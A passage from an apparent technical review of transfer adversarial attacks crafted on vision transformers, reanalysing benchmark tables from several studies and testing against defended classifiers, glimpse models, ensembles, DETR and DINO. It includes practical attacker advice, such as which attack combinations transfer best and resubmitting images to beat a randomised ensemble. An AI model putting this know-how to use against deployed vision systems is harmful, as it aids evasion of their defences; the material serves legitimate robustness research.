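|---|---|---|---|
| Redundancy attack (LL2S) | 85.8 | 84.3 | 75.6 |
| ATT | 75.0 | 70.1 | 63.9 |
| VDC | 68.7 | 63.9 | 59.3 |
| TGR | 68.5 | 68.9 | 61.7 |
| FPR | 64.2 | 73.1 | 62.1 |
| SAPR | 62.8 | 63.0 | 56.4 |
| PNA with PatchOut | 59.6 | 58.3 | 53.6 |
| Self-ensemble with refinement | 53.1 | 69.2 | 54.6 |
| FDAP | 46.4 | 53.7 | 48.4 |
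| ATA | 12.5 | 51.1 | 47.3 |

Three of these attacks have not come up before. VDC adds virtual connections to the backward pass, which carry gradients from deeper attention maps and feed-forward layers. FDAP makes the features in the middle layers less diverse. ATA disturbs uncertain attention and sensitive token embeddings. Its results look erratic (87.0% on VGG-16 but 24.6% on ResNet-50 and 8.4% on Swin), which may point to a fault in the implementation. This ATA is unrelated to the CNN attack of the same name, which did very badly in the experiments of Wei and colleagues.

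The published average is a poor measure of transfer because it combines the seven unseen models in the table with five defences and the ViT itself. The nine attacks that use the ViT as their source fool it 95.3% to 100% of the time, which raises their averages. Self-ensemble with refinement, for which the ViT is an unseen target, fools it 66.3% of the time. Without the ViT column, self-ensemble with refinement moves ahead of SAPR, with an average of 53.6% against 52.8%.

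The choice of targets matters even more. Self-ensemble with refinement beats PNA with PatchOut by about 11 points on CNNs but trails it by 6.5 on transformers. Most of that deficit comes from PiT (41.5% against 55.8%), and self-ensemble is slightly ahead on Swin. This pattern may arise because the convolutions in the refinement modules make the source more like a CNN, or because the two methods were tested with different source models.

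With 1,000 images, a success rate near 60% has a standard error of about 1.5 points, so the gap between VDC and TGR on transformers is too small to rank them. The redundancy attack's lead of more than ten points is far too large to be due to chance.

### What the benchmark leaves open

The benchmark has no result for plain momentum from a ViT, so it doesn't show how much each method adds. Liu and colleagues' experiments may supply that baseline. The redundancy attack averages 85.0% on the benchmark's seven unseen, undefended models, and Liu and colleagues published the same figure for seven models, so the two sets of results probably come from nearly the same set-up. Their momentum attack reached 47.9%. From that baseline, PNA with PatchOut would gain 11 points, TGR 21 and the redundancy attack 37. The matching figures also mean the benchmark may not be an independent check on the redundancy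 attack.

The size of TGR's lead over PNA is doubtful, because the benchmark ran PNA with PatchOut and TGR without it. TGR finished 10.6 points ahead on the benchmark's four CNNs. Zhang, Huang and colleagues tested both methods with and without PatchOut, and from ViT-B/16, TGR alone reached 42.7% on four CNNs while PNA with PatchOut reached 42.6%. The two studies used different targets, but the benchmark's version of PNA may also be weak, because it fooled its own source on only 95.3% of the images and the description of the attack omits the L2 term.

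ATT has a similar advantage over TGR, because it includes its own rule for leaving out patches. Zhang, Huang and colleagues found that adding PatchOut to TGR on ViT-B/16 raised its average by 2.4 points on transformers and 4.0 on CNNs. Gains of that size would narrow ATT's lead of more than six points on transformers and reverse its one-point lead on CNNs.

The benchmark results for FPR also differ from those of Ren and colleagues, who found that FPR beat TGR by about seven points with ViT-B, averaged over transformers and CNNs. In the benchmark, FPR leads TGR by only half a point over the seven unseen models and trails it by more than four points on transformers. This may be because FPR is sensitive to the choice of blocks, and the best blocks for one set of targets may not be the best for another.

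### What makes a comparison unfair?

Wang and colleagues found that several attacks did not beat older methods under the same settings. With ResNet-50 as the source model, VMI, an older attack designed for CNNs, averaged 52.7%, while two later gradient attacks, AI-FGTM and AdaMSI-FGM, averaged 36.3% and 39.9%. Plain momentum reached 38.3%, so AI-FGTM was worse than the method it was meant to improve. Wang and colleagues saw the same problem among attacks that transform the image, some of which had appeared strong because they had been compared with gradient attacks instead of other image transformations.

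They therefore advise against ranking attacks from different categories, since an attacker can often combine them. For example, OPS fools PiT, Visformer and Swin 96.2% of the time on average with ResNet-50 as the source, while the redundancy attack averages 85.8% with a ViT as the source. But OPS varies the image and the redundancy attack varies the model, so we can't tell from these scores whether a CNN is the better source or how well the two attacks would work together.

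They also recommend saving each adversarial image in an ordinary format before testing it, because some studies test images with fractional pixel values, which a saved file cannot store. In the ten-step example at the start, BIM moved a pixel by 6.4, which would be rounded to 6 in a PNG file. Rounding changes a pixel value by at most 0.5, a small part of a budget of 16, but JPEG compression can change it much more.

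An attack's success also depends on the target's weights. Recent versions of the standard ResNets had stronger training and resist attacks better, and Wang and colleagues recommend using them. This may be why ResNet-50 is the hardest CNN target for all ten transformer attacks.

Comparisons are also unfair when methods use different amounts of computation. Wang and colleagues ask researchers to report how much they use, because many recent attacks gain their strength by computing gradients on several altered copies of each image. Their own tables give success rates without running times, which favors methods that need more computation. The redundancy attack is the clearest example, since its strongest settings take far more computation than TGR does.

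### The comparison of 2021

Wei and colleagues compared their dual attack with eleven others, using four source models and eight target transformers. For each target, they averaged the success rate over the sources, excluding cases where the source and target were the same model. The table gives the mean of these rates over the eight targets, in per cent, for seven of the twelve attacks.

| Attack | Eight transformers | Four normal CNNs |
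|---|---|---|
| Dual attack with L2 term | 58.67 | 42.61 |
| SGM | 52.28 | 31.73 |
| MI | 49.10 | 35.63 |
| DI | 45.55 | 28.98 |
| Self-ensemble | 32.18 | 14.96 |
| BIM | 26.21 | 14.22 |
| FGSM | 20.55 | 18.75 |

They advertised an average improvement of 15.86% on transformers over MI and SGM. This is the mean of two relative gains, because 58.67 is 19.5% higher than 49.10 and 12.2% higher than 52.28. In percentage points, the gains are 9.6 and 6.4. On normal CNNs, they are 7.0 and 10.9 points. (The advertised relative gain there is 27.68%, but the published rates give 26.9%.)

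Wei and colleagues built all the iterated attacks on BIM. This makes the table consistent, but it compares self-ensemble without momentum with MI, whose main feature is momentum. The two methods work together, so the 17-point gap between them doesn't mean that an attacker should choose one over the other. Self-ensemble adds 6.0 points over BIM on transformers and 0.7 on CNNs.

Even these gains probably understate what the method can do, because only one of the four source models, ViT-B/16, clearly suits it. Wei and colleagues themselves blamed the shortage of class tokens in PiT-B and Visformer-S for limiting its results.

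The published averages allow a rough correction. On the four transformers that never served as sources, self-ensemble raises BIM's average success rate by 7.4 points. If it had no effect with PiT-B or Visformer-S as the source, its average gain with the other two sources would be about twice that, or 14.7 points. Plain momentum would still be ahead on average, but self-ensemble would no longer look like a failure.

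Wei and colleagues left out token refinement because it requires training on ImageNet, which they considered unfair in both data access and the computation required. That is reasonable when comparing attacks that need only a pretrained model. But in Naseer and colleagues' experiments, refinement provided more than half of the gain on ResNet-152, so the 2021 comparison provides little evidence about their full method.

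### The same four sources with momentum

Zhang, Huang and colleagues repeated much of this protocol in 2023, with the same four sources and the same eight target transformers, but used momentum in every attack. Each cell in the table below gives two average success rates in per cent, first for the seven unseen transformers and then for the four undefended CNNs.

| Source | MI | SGM | VMI | PNA | TGR |
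|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 49.9 / 29.0 | 58.9 / 27.8 | 62.4 / 41.3 | 62.8 / 38.8 | 69.8 / 42.7 |
| PiT-B | 36.7 / 32.0 | 61.6 / 44.1 | 51.1 / 44.2 | 63.9 / 54.6 | 78.7 / 68.0 |
| CaiT-S-24 | 70.1 / 43.7 | 81.5 / 46.4 | 76.2 / 52.4 | 79.2 / 52.1 | 84.8 / 54.0 |
| Visformer-S | 42.5 / 40.8 | 37.3 / 37.4 | 55.2 / 52.1 | 54.9 / 52.1 | 62.7 / 62.2 |
| All four | 49.8 / 36.4 | 59.8 / 38.9 | 61.2 / 47.5 | 65.2 / 49.4 | 74.0 / 56.7 |

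TGR has the highest average in every row. Zhang, Huang and colleagues claimed average gains of 8.8% on transformers and 6.2% on CNNs. These are percentage-point gains over PNA, their strongest baseline. The CNN figure includes three adversarially trained models. On the four undefended CNNs, the gain is 7.3 points.

TGR's lead over PNA varies widely by source model. On transformer targets, it ranges from 5.6 points with CaiT-S-24 to 14.8 with PiT-B. On CNN targets, it ranges from 1.9 points to 13.4 with the same two sources. When both methods also use PatchOut, the reported lead across all types of target falls to 4.9 points.

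The order of the other attacks also depends on the source. SGM beats PNA on transformers when the source is CaiT-S-24, but does worse than plain momentum when the source is Visformer-S. PNA's average lead over VMI on CNNs comes entirely from PiT-B. With ViT-B/16, VMI is 2.6 points ahead, and with the other two sources they are practically tied. Someone who tested only ViT-B/16 as a source could have concluded that VMI, which was designed for CNNs, transfers to them better than PNA, though VMI needs extra gradients at every step.

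Plain momentum, which appears in both this table and the one from 2021, averages 49.1% in one study and 49.8% in the other on transformers, and 35.6% and 36.4% on CNNs. These results are close enough that comparing the two studies shows the effect of the base attack. On transformers, SGM rises from 52.3% with BIM to 59.8% with momentum, about level with the dual attack's 58.7%. The dual attack's lead over SGM on transformers in 2021 was therefore no larger than the benefit SGM gets from momentum, which the L2 term partly imitates.

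PNA with momentum, but without PatchOut or the L2 term, averages 65.2% on transformers and 49.4% on CNNs. Both averages are more than six points higher than the full dual attack's without momentum. An attacker who has read only the 2021 results would probably choose a weaker combination.

### The results side by side

The table below lists the main results and the conditions that produced them. The last two columns give average success rates in per cent, with the number of target models for each source in brackets. The rates from Naseer and colleagues are fooling rates.

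| Study | Attack | Source | Base attack | Image selection | Transformers | CNNs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naseer and colleagues | Self-ensemble | DeiT-B | Momentum | 5,000 that ResNet-50 and ViT-S classify correctly | 76.6 (5) | 55.3 (4) |
| | Self-ensemble with refinement | DeiT-B | Momentum | Same | 85.4 (5) | 71.2 (4) |
| Wei and colleagues | Self-ensemble | Four ViTs | BIM | 1,000 that all models classify correctly | 32.2 (7) | 15.0 (4) |
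| | Dual attack with L2 term | Four ViTs | BIM | Same | 58.7 (7) | 42.6 (4) |
| Zhang, Huang and colleagues | PNA | Same four ViTs | Momentum | 1,000, with clean accuracy near 100% | 65.2 (7) | 49.4 (4) |
| | TGR | Same four ViTs | Momentum | Same | 74.0 (7) | 56.7 (4) |
| Wang and colleagues | PNA with PatchOut | ViT | Momentum | Standard set of 1,000, no selection by target stated | 59.6 (3) | 58.3 (4) |
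| | Self-ensemble with refinement | Its own trained model | Momentum | Same | 53.1 (3) | 69.2 (4) |
| | TGR | ViT | Momentum | Same | 68.5 (3) | 68.9 (4) |

SAGA has no row because none of these four studies used it as a transfer attack, although Naseer and colleagues describe Mahmood and colleagues, who proposed SAGA, as exploring a mixed ensemble to improve transferability. SAGA's 87.3% on ImageNet is a white-box rate, so it can be compared only with the 95.3% to 100% that attacks in the benchmark reached on their own source model.

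### Why self-ensemble's results vary so much

Self-ensemble without refinement scores 76.6% on transformers in one study and 32.2% in another. Much of the difference comes from the base attack. When Naseer and colleagues used PGD, which is almost the same as BIM, self-ensemble on DeiT-B averaged 55.9% on the same transformers, and its average on CNNs fell from 55.3% to 32.6%.

The choice of source model also matters within a single family. With momentum, self-ensemble adds 9.9 points on CNNs when the source is DeiT-B, 4.4 with DeiT-S and nothing with DeiT-T, the smallest of the three. Self-ensemble would therefore look useless against CNNs in a comparison that used only DeiT-T, although token refinement would still help.

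The gain from refinement also depends on the base attack. With DeiT-B as the source model and momentum as the base attack, refinement adds 15.9 points over self-ensemble on CNNs and 8.7 on transformers. When input diversity is added to momentum, those gains fall to 6.3 and 1.3 points. An attacker who already uses input diversity and wants to fool another transformer would therefore gain very little from training the refinement modules.

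### Does image selection change the ranking?

Requiring every target to classify the clean images correctly lowers the reported success rates. Results on Inception-v3 give an idea of the size of the effect. TGR's success rate against it was 47.5% with ViT-B/16 as the source model in the experiments of Zhang, Huang and colleagues, and 61.4% with the benchmark's ViT, a difference of 13.9 points.

BIM images from ResNet-50 fooled Inception-v3 on only 17.7% of the benchmark's images, so it probably misclassifies no more than about that share of the clean ones. If it did misclassify 17.7%, and TGR fooled it on 47.5% of the rest, the total would be

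17.7 + 0.823 × 47.5 = 56.8%

Clean errors could therefore account for at most about 9 of the 13.9 points. The rest must have another cause, such as different weights or images.

Clean errors raise the success rates of all attacks on a given target, so they rarely change the ranking within one study, but they do shrink the gaps between attacks. If a target misclassifies 20% of the clean images and these stay wrong under attack, two attacks that fool it on 40% and 60% of the remaining images have success rates of 52% and 68% overall, which reduces the gap from 20 points to 16.

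### A closer comparison

Measuring how much each method adds to momentum within its own study removes some of these differences. The best source models for this are DeiT-B and ViT-B/16, which have the same layout and a class token in every block. The gains are in percentage points.

| Addition to momentum | Source | Gain on other transformers | Gain on CNNs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-ensemble | DeiT-B | 11.3 | 9.9 |
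| PNA | ViT-B/16 | 12.9 | 9.8 |
| TGR | ViT-B/16 | 19.9 | 13.7 |
| Self-ensemble with refinement | DeiT-B | 20.0 | 25.8 |

On this evidence, self-ensemble is about as good as PNA when the source model suits it. The 2021 comparison gives a very different impression. Self-ensemble with refinement matches TGR on transformers and does much better on CNNs, but it needs labelled data and up to a day of training. The benchmark results are consistent with these findings for PNA and for CNNs, where self-ensemble with refinement does much better. On transformers, however, the benchmark results put self-ensemble with refinement behind both PNA and TGR.

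The gains still come from different images, targets and measures. DeiT-B also starts from a higher baseline (65.4% on transformers, compared with 49.9% for ViT-B/16), which leaves it less room to improve. One of its five target transformers, ViT-S, was already at 84.7% with momentum alone.

A fair test would run all four attacks on DeiT-B with momentum, use the same images and targets, and apply PatchOut to every attack or to none. It should report self-ensemble with and without refinement to show how much the extra training data helps. A second run on Visformer-S would show how much PNA and TGR gain from working on a model with no class token. The experiment would need little compute because all the source models are public and the refinement modules are quick to train.

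## Do these perturbations fool defended classifiers and other vision systems?

Attacks computed on ViTs are much less successful against defended classifiers, and their ranking by success rate changes. They can also harm other vision systems, such as object detectors, even though the attacker computes the perturbation using only a classifier.

### CNNs trained on transferred perturbations

Wei and colleagues tested three CNNs whose training included transfer attacks, in the form of adversarial images crafted on several other models. Two of the CNNs were based on Inception-v3 and one on Inception-ResNet-v2. Averaged over the four source ViTs, the dual attack with the L2 term fooled them 22.38% of the time, compared with 21.53% for plain momentum (MI). This lead of less than one point is down from 7.0 points on ordinary CNNs.

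The paper nevertheless reports an average improvement of 23.52% on these models. This is the mean of its relative gains over two methods, about 4% over MI and 43% over the skip gradient method (SGM), which does poorly on defended CNNs.

The dual attack in this comparison does not use momentum, so its results do not show that removing the attention gradient is useless against defences. PNA alone roughly doubled the success of plain BIM on defended networks. Zhang, Huang and colleagues used momentum in every attack and obtained the following success rates on three adversarially trained CNNs, in per cent, averaged over the four sources.

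| Attack | Without PatchOut | With PatchOut |
|---|---|---|
| SGM | 19.5 | 21.1 |
| MI | 21.1 | 23.0 |
| PNA | 29.3 | 33.6 |
| VMI | 31.5 | 34.4 |
| TGR | 33.8 | 37.2 |

PNA adds about eight points to momentum against these defences, but VMI, which does not modify the attention gradient, does slightly better than PNA. TGR leads VMI by only 2.3 points, compared with 9.2 on undefended CNNs, and most of that lead comes from PiT-B. With ViT-B/16 as the source, TGR and VMI are practically tied (29.3% and 29.0%).

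In Zhang, Huang and colleagues' tables, TGR's average falls from 56.7% on undefended CNNs to 33.8% on adversarially trained ones, a loss of about two-fifths. They described this difference as small, which the figures don't support, and took it as a sign that images from ViTs expose defects that both kinds of CNN share.

### Does the defence depend on the source?

The same team also tested a 152-layer ResNet as the source, which lets us compare a CNN source with the ViTs. Inception-ResNet-v2 is a convenient target because the tests include both an ordinary and an adversarially trained version. Each cell gives the success rate in per cent, and the ViT columns average the four sources.

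| Attack | ResNet to ordinary version | ViTs to ordinary version | ResNet to defended version | ViTs to defended version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MI | 50.8 | 32.4 | 11.7 | 17.6 |
| VMI | 58.6 | 43.8 | 21.5 | 26.8 |
| TGR | 67.6 | 51.8 | 17.2 | 28.4 |

Under all three attacks, the ResNet is a better source than the ViTs against the ordinary network but a worse one against the defended network. Adversarial training reduced the success rate of the ResNet's MI images by more than three-quarters, and that of the ViTs' MI images by less than half.

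The obvious explanation is that the defended network learned to resist the kind of perturbation it was trained on, which came from CNNs. It may also have learned to rely less on fine texture, which would weaken perturbations from a CNN more. Either way, training only on images from CNNs may not protect a network equally well against images from ViTs. The experiment used only one target and one CNN source, so it would be more convincing with several of each.

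A defender can also train a ViT adversarially, as Mahmood and colleagues did on CIFAR-10. They used friendly adversarial training, which stops the training attack a few steps after it crosses the decision boundary. With one step past the boundary, ViT-L-16's clean accuracy fell from 99.1% to 94.2%, and its robust accuracy was 47.0% against white-box PGD and 19.6% against a stronger version of PGD that adjusts its own step size. With ten steps, the two robust accuracies rose to 55.4% and 33.6%, still below the 64.8% and 44.5% of a ResNet-164 trained in the same way. A transfer attack would normally do less damage than these white-box attacks.

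### The defences in the 2026 benchmark

The 2026 benchmark of Wang and colleagues covers five defences of four kinds:

- Adversarial training adds adversarial images, with their correct labels, to the training set.
- Denoising passes the image through a network trained to remove perturbations before the classifier sees it.
- Randomised smoothing classifies many copies of the image with different random noise added and returns the most common answer.
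- Diffusion purification adds noise to the image and then uses a generative model to reconstruct a clean version.

Across the benchmark's five defences, the mean success rate is about 58% for the redundancy attack, 45% for TGR, 41% for self-ensemble with refinement and 38% for PNA with PatchOut. These figures come from removing the undefended results from the benchmark's published averages. The redundancy attack keeps its large lead. Self-ensemble with refinement finishes ahead of PNA, as it did on CNNs, but the two attacks use different source models.

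Clean errors may inflate these rates considerably, because defended models can misclassify many images without any attack. *On Inherent Adversarial Robustness of Active Vision Systems* (Mukherjee, Ibrayev and Roy, 2024) used an adversarially trained ResNet-50 whose accuracy was 47.91% on clean ImageNet images and 47.37% under a momentum attack crafted on ResNet-34 at a budget of 8. Counting every error as a success would give the attack a rate of 52.6%, although it lowered accuracy by only about half a percentage point.

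### Models that look more than once

Mukherjee and colleagues were mainly interested in classifiers that take several glimpses of an image, roughly the way a person's eyes move around a scene. Neither of the two models they tested was designed as a defence.

GFNet first shrinks the whole image to 96 by 96 pixels and makes a prediction. A second network then selects where to crop a patch of the same size from the original image. GFNet repeats this, taking the earlier views into account. Normally it stops once its prediction is confident enough, but in these tests it always ran every step. FALcon starts from a grid of fixed points and expands a box around each one that seems to contain part of an object. It then classifies the contents of the highest-scoring box.

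The table shows percentage accuracy on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images, attacked with ResNet-34 as the source model. All four targets use a ResNet-50 as the classifier.

| Target | PGD | MI |
|---|---|---|
| Standard ResNet-50 | 31.5 | 20.2 |
| FALcon | 49.8 | 37.0 |
| GFNet | 57.8 | 48.6 |
| Adversarially trained ResNet-50 | 47.6 | 47.4 |

GFNet classifies more attacked images correctly than the adversarially trained model, but mostly because its clean accuracy is much higher. The three models without adversarial training have clean accuracies of 73% to 76%, so MI lowers GFNet's accuracy by about 27 points, while it barely lowers the adversarially trained model's.

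Mukherjee and colleagues attribute the advantage to the low resolution at which the glimpse models learn and the variety of their viewpoints. A perturbation that ruins the view from one point may leave the view from another intact. Their results with ResNet-50 as the source fit this explanation. GFNet still classifies 51.9% of the PGD images correctly, while the standard ResNet-50 gets every one wrong, as expected when the source and target are the same model.

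Both source models in these tests are CNNs. Shrinking an image removes fine detail first, so a perturbation from a ViT, whose gradient has relatively more low-frequency energy, might survive the shrinking better. The attacker also knew nothing about the glimpses. An attacker who knew about them could craft a perturbation that works on many crops and sizes. Input diversity already does something close to this.

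### A ViT and a CNN together

Mahmood and colleagues' mixed ensemble picks a ViT or a Big Transfer model (BiT) at random for each image. It failed against SAGA, but they also tested it against an attacker without the models' weights.

This attacker has more access than the usual transfer attacker, because it holds all of the defence's training images and can query the defence for their labels. It trains a substitute model on those labels, starting from a ViT-B-32 pretrained on the same large collection as the defence. It then crafts adversarial images on the substitute and submits them to the ensemble. On CIFAR-10, the ensemble's robust accuracy was 57%, 26.2 points above that of a single model. Its clean accuracy was 98.2%, so the defence lost almost no accuracy on ordinary images.

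In preliminary tests on single models, the target's robust accuracy depended heavily on the substitute model. The table gives this accuracy on CIFAR-10 in per cent, so a lower figure means a better substitute.

| Target | Substitute | Training images available | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-56 | VGG-16 | 10% | 22.6 |
| ResNet-56 | VGG-16 | 100% | 4.8 |
| ViT-B-16 | VGG-16 | 10% | 79.9 |
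| ViT-B-16 | VGG-16 | 100% | 46.8 |
| ViT-L-16 | VGG-16 | 10% | 84.4 |
| ViT-L-16 | ViT-B-32, not pretrained | 10% | 92.4 |
| ViT-L-16 | ViT-B-32, pretrained | 10% | 53.0 |

(The paper's text gives the 46.8% to ViT-L-16 instead of ViT-B-16.)

Attacks from a CNN substitute that almost completely defeat another CNN are far less effective against a ViT, which again fits the pattern of attacks transferring better within an architecture family. But without pretraining, the ViT substitute was worse than the CNN even though it shared the target's architecture, probably because it was trained on only a tenth of CIFAR-10, or 5,000 images. Naseer and colleagues noted that training ViTs from scratch on small datasets is unstable. Pretraining the substitute lowered the target's accuracy by almost 40 points, so an attacker who knows what kind of data the defender used for pretraining has a large advantage.

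The 57% result covers only CIFAR-10, because the full attack requires so much computation, and it predates the attacks designed for ViTs. Mahmood and colleagues also tried CNNs as substitutes for attacking the ensemble, but these were less effective than the ViT. A harder test would train both a CNN and a ViT as substitutes and blend their gradients, as SAGA does with the real models.

Random selection also helps an attacker who can submit the same image repeatedly. If the two models are chosen equally often, an average error of 43% means that their separate error rates add up to 86%, so between 43% and 86% of the images must fool at least one of them. An image that fools only one model succeeds half the time, but over three submissions it has an 87.5% chance of succeeding at least once. Whether this matters depends on the application, since a login system might lock the attacker out after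 a failure, while a photo-sharing site might accept the same upload again.

A second test used RayS, an attack that searches for an adversarial image by sending the defence up to 10,000 altered versions and using only the labels it returns. The ensemble raised robust accuracy by 66.5 points on CIFAR-10, 73 on CIFAR-100 and 32.1 on ImageNet. Some of this gain may have little to do with transfer, because the ensemble can return different labels for the same image, which easily misdirects a search that relies on single answers. An attacker could reduce this effect by repeating each query.

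### Object detection

Naseer and colleagues tested whether perturbations made with a classifier also harm DETR, an object detector. DETR handles images of about 896 by 896 pixels, while the source DeiTs take 224 by 224, so they cut each image into 16 tiles, attacked each tile separately, and put the tiles back together. Since the tiles have no labels, they used the class that the source model predicted for each tile before the attack.

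The table gives the mean average precision (mAP) of DETR, an object detector, under attack. mAP is higher when a detector finds the right objects and places boxes around them accurately, so lower figures mean more damage. Without an attack, DETR's mAP was 38.5 on 5,000 images from the COCO collection.

| Source | Momentum | Momentum, refined self-ensemble | Input diversity | Input diversity, refined self-ensemble |
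|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-T | 24.0 | 19.7 | 20.5 | 13.7 |
| DeiT-S | 23.7 | 19.0 | 20.3 | 12.0 |
| DeiT-B | 22.9 | 16.9 | 19.9 | 11.1 |

With DeiT-B and input diversity, the ordinary attack removes about half of DETR's mAP, and refined self-ensemble removes over 70%. Using a larger source model also improves the refined attack more than the ordinary one. Naseer and colleagues chose DETR for its transformer layers, but a CNN processes the image before it reaches them. Transfer from ViTs to CNNs may therefore explain as much of the damage as the self-attention that the source and the detector share.

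### Segmentation and vision-language models

The other target was DINO, a ViT trained without labels, whose attention maps can separate an object from its background. The Jaccard index measures the quality of this segmentation by dividing the area that the predicted and true outlines share by the total area they cover. On about 1,200 images from PASCAL VOC, DINO scored 42.7 without an attack. Input diversity on DeiT-B lowered the score to 32.0, and refined self-ensemble lowered it to 31.0, only one point further.

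Naseer and colleagues wrote that their method's transfer to DINO improves well with the size of the source model. But with input diversity, the score improved only slightly, from 31.4 for DeiT-T to 31.3 for DeiT-S and 31.0 for DeiT-B (lower is better).

The Jaccard index may not have been able to fall much further, because even a meaningless outline overlaps the object to some extent. If an object fills 30% of an image and a random mask covers half the image, they share about 15% of the image and together cover 65%, for a score of 23. The attack's aim may matter too, because DINO's outlines depend on where its attention goes, and a perturbation can raise the classification loss without changing the attention much.

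Vision-language models, which describe images or answer questions about them, often use a ViT to encode the image. Here too, a perturbation that changes a classifier's label won't necessarily change the features that the language model uses. DETR and DINO responded so differently that neither result is a reliable guide to how susceptible vision-language models are.
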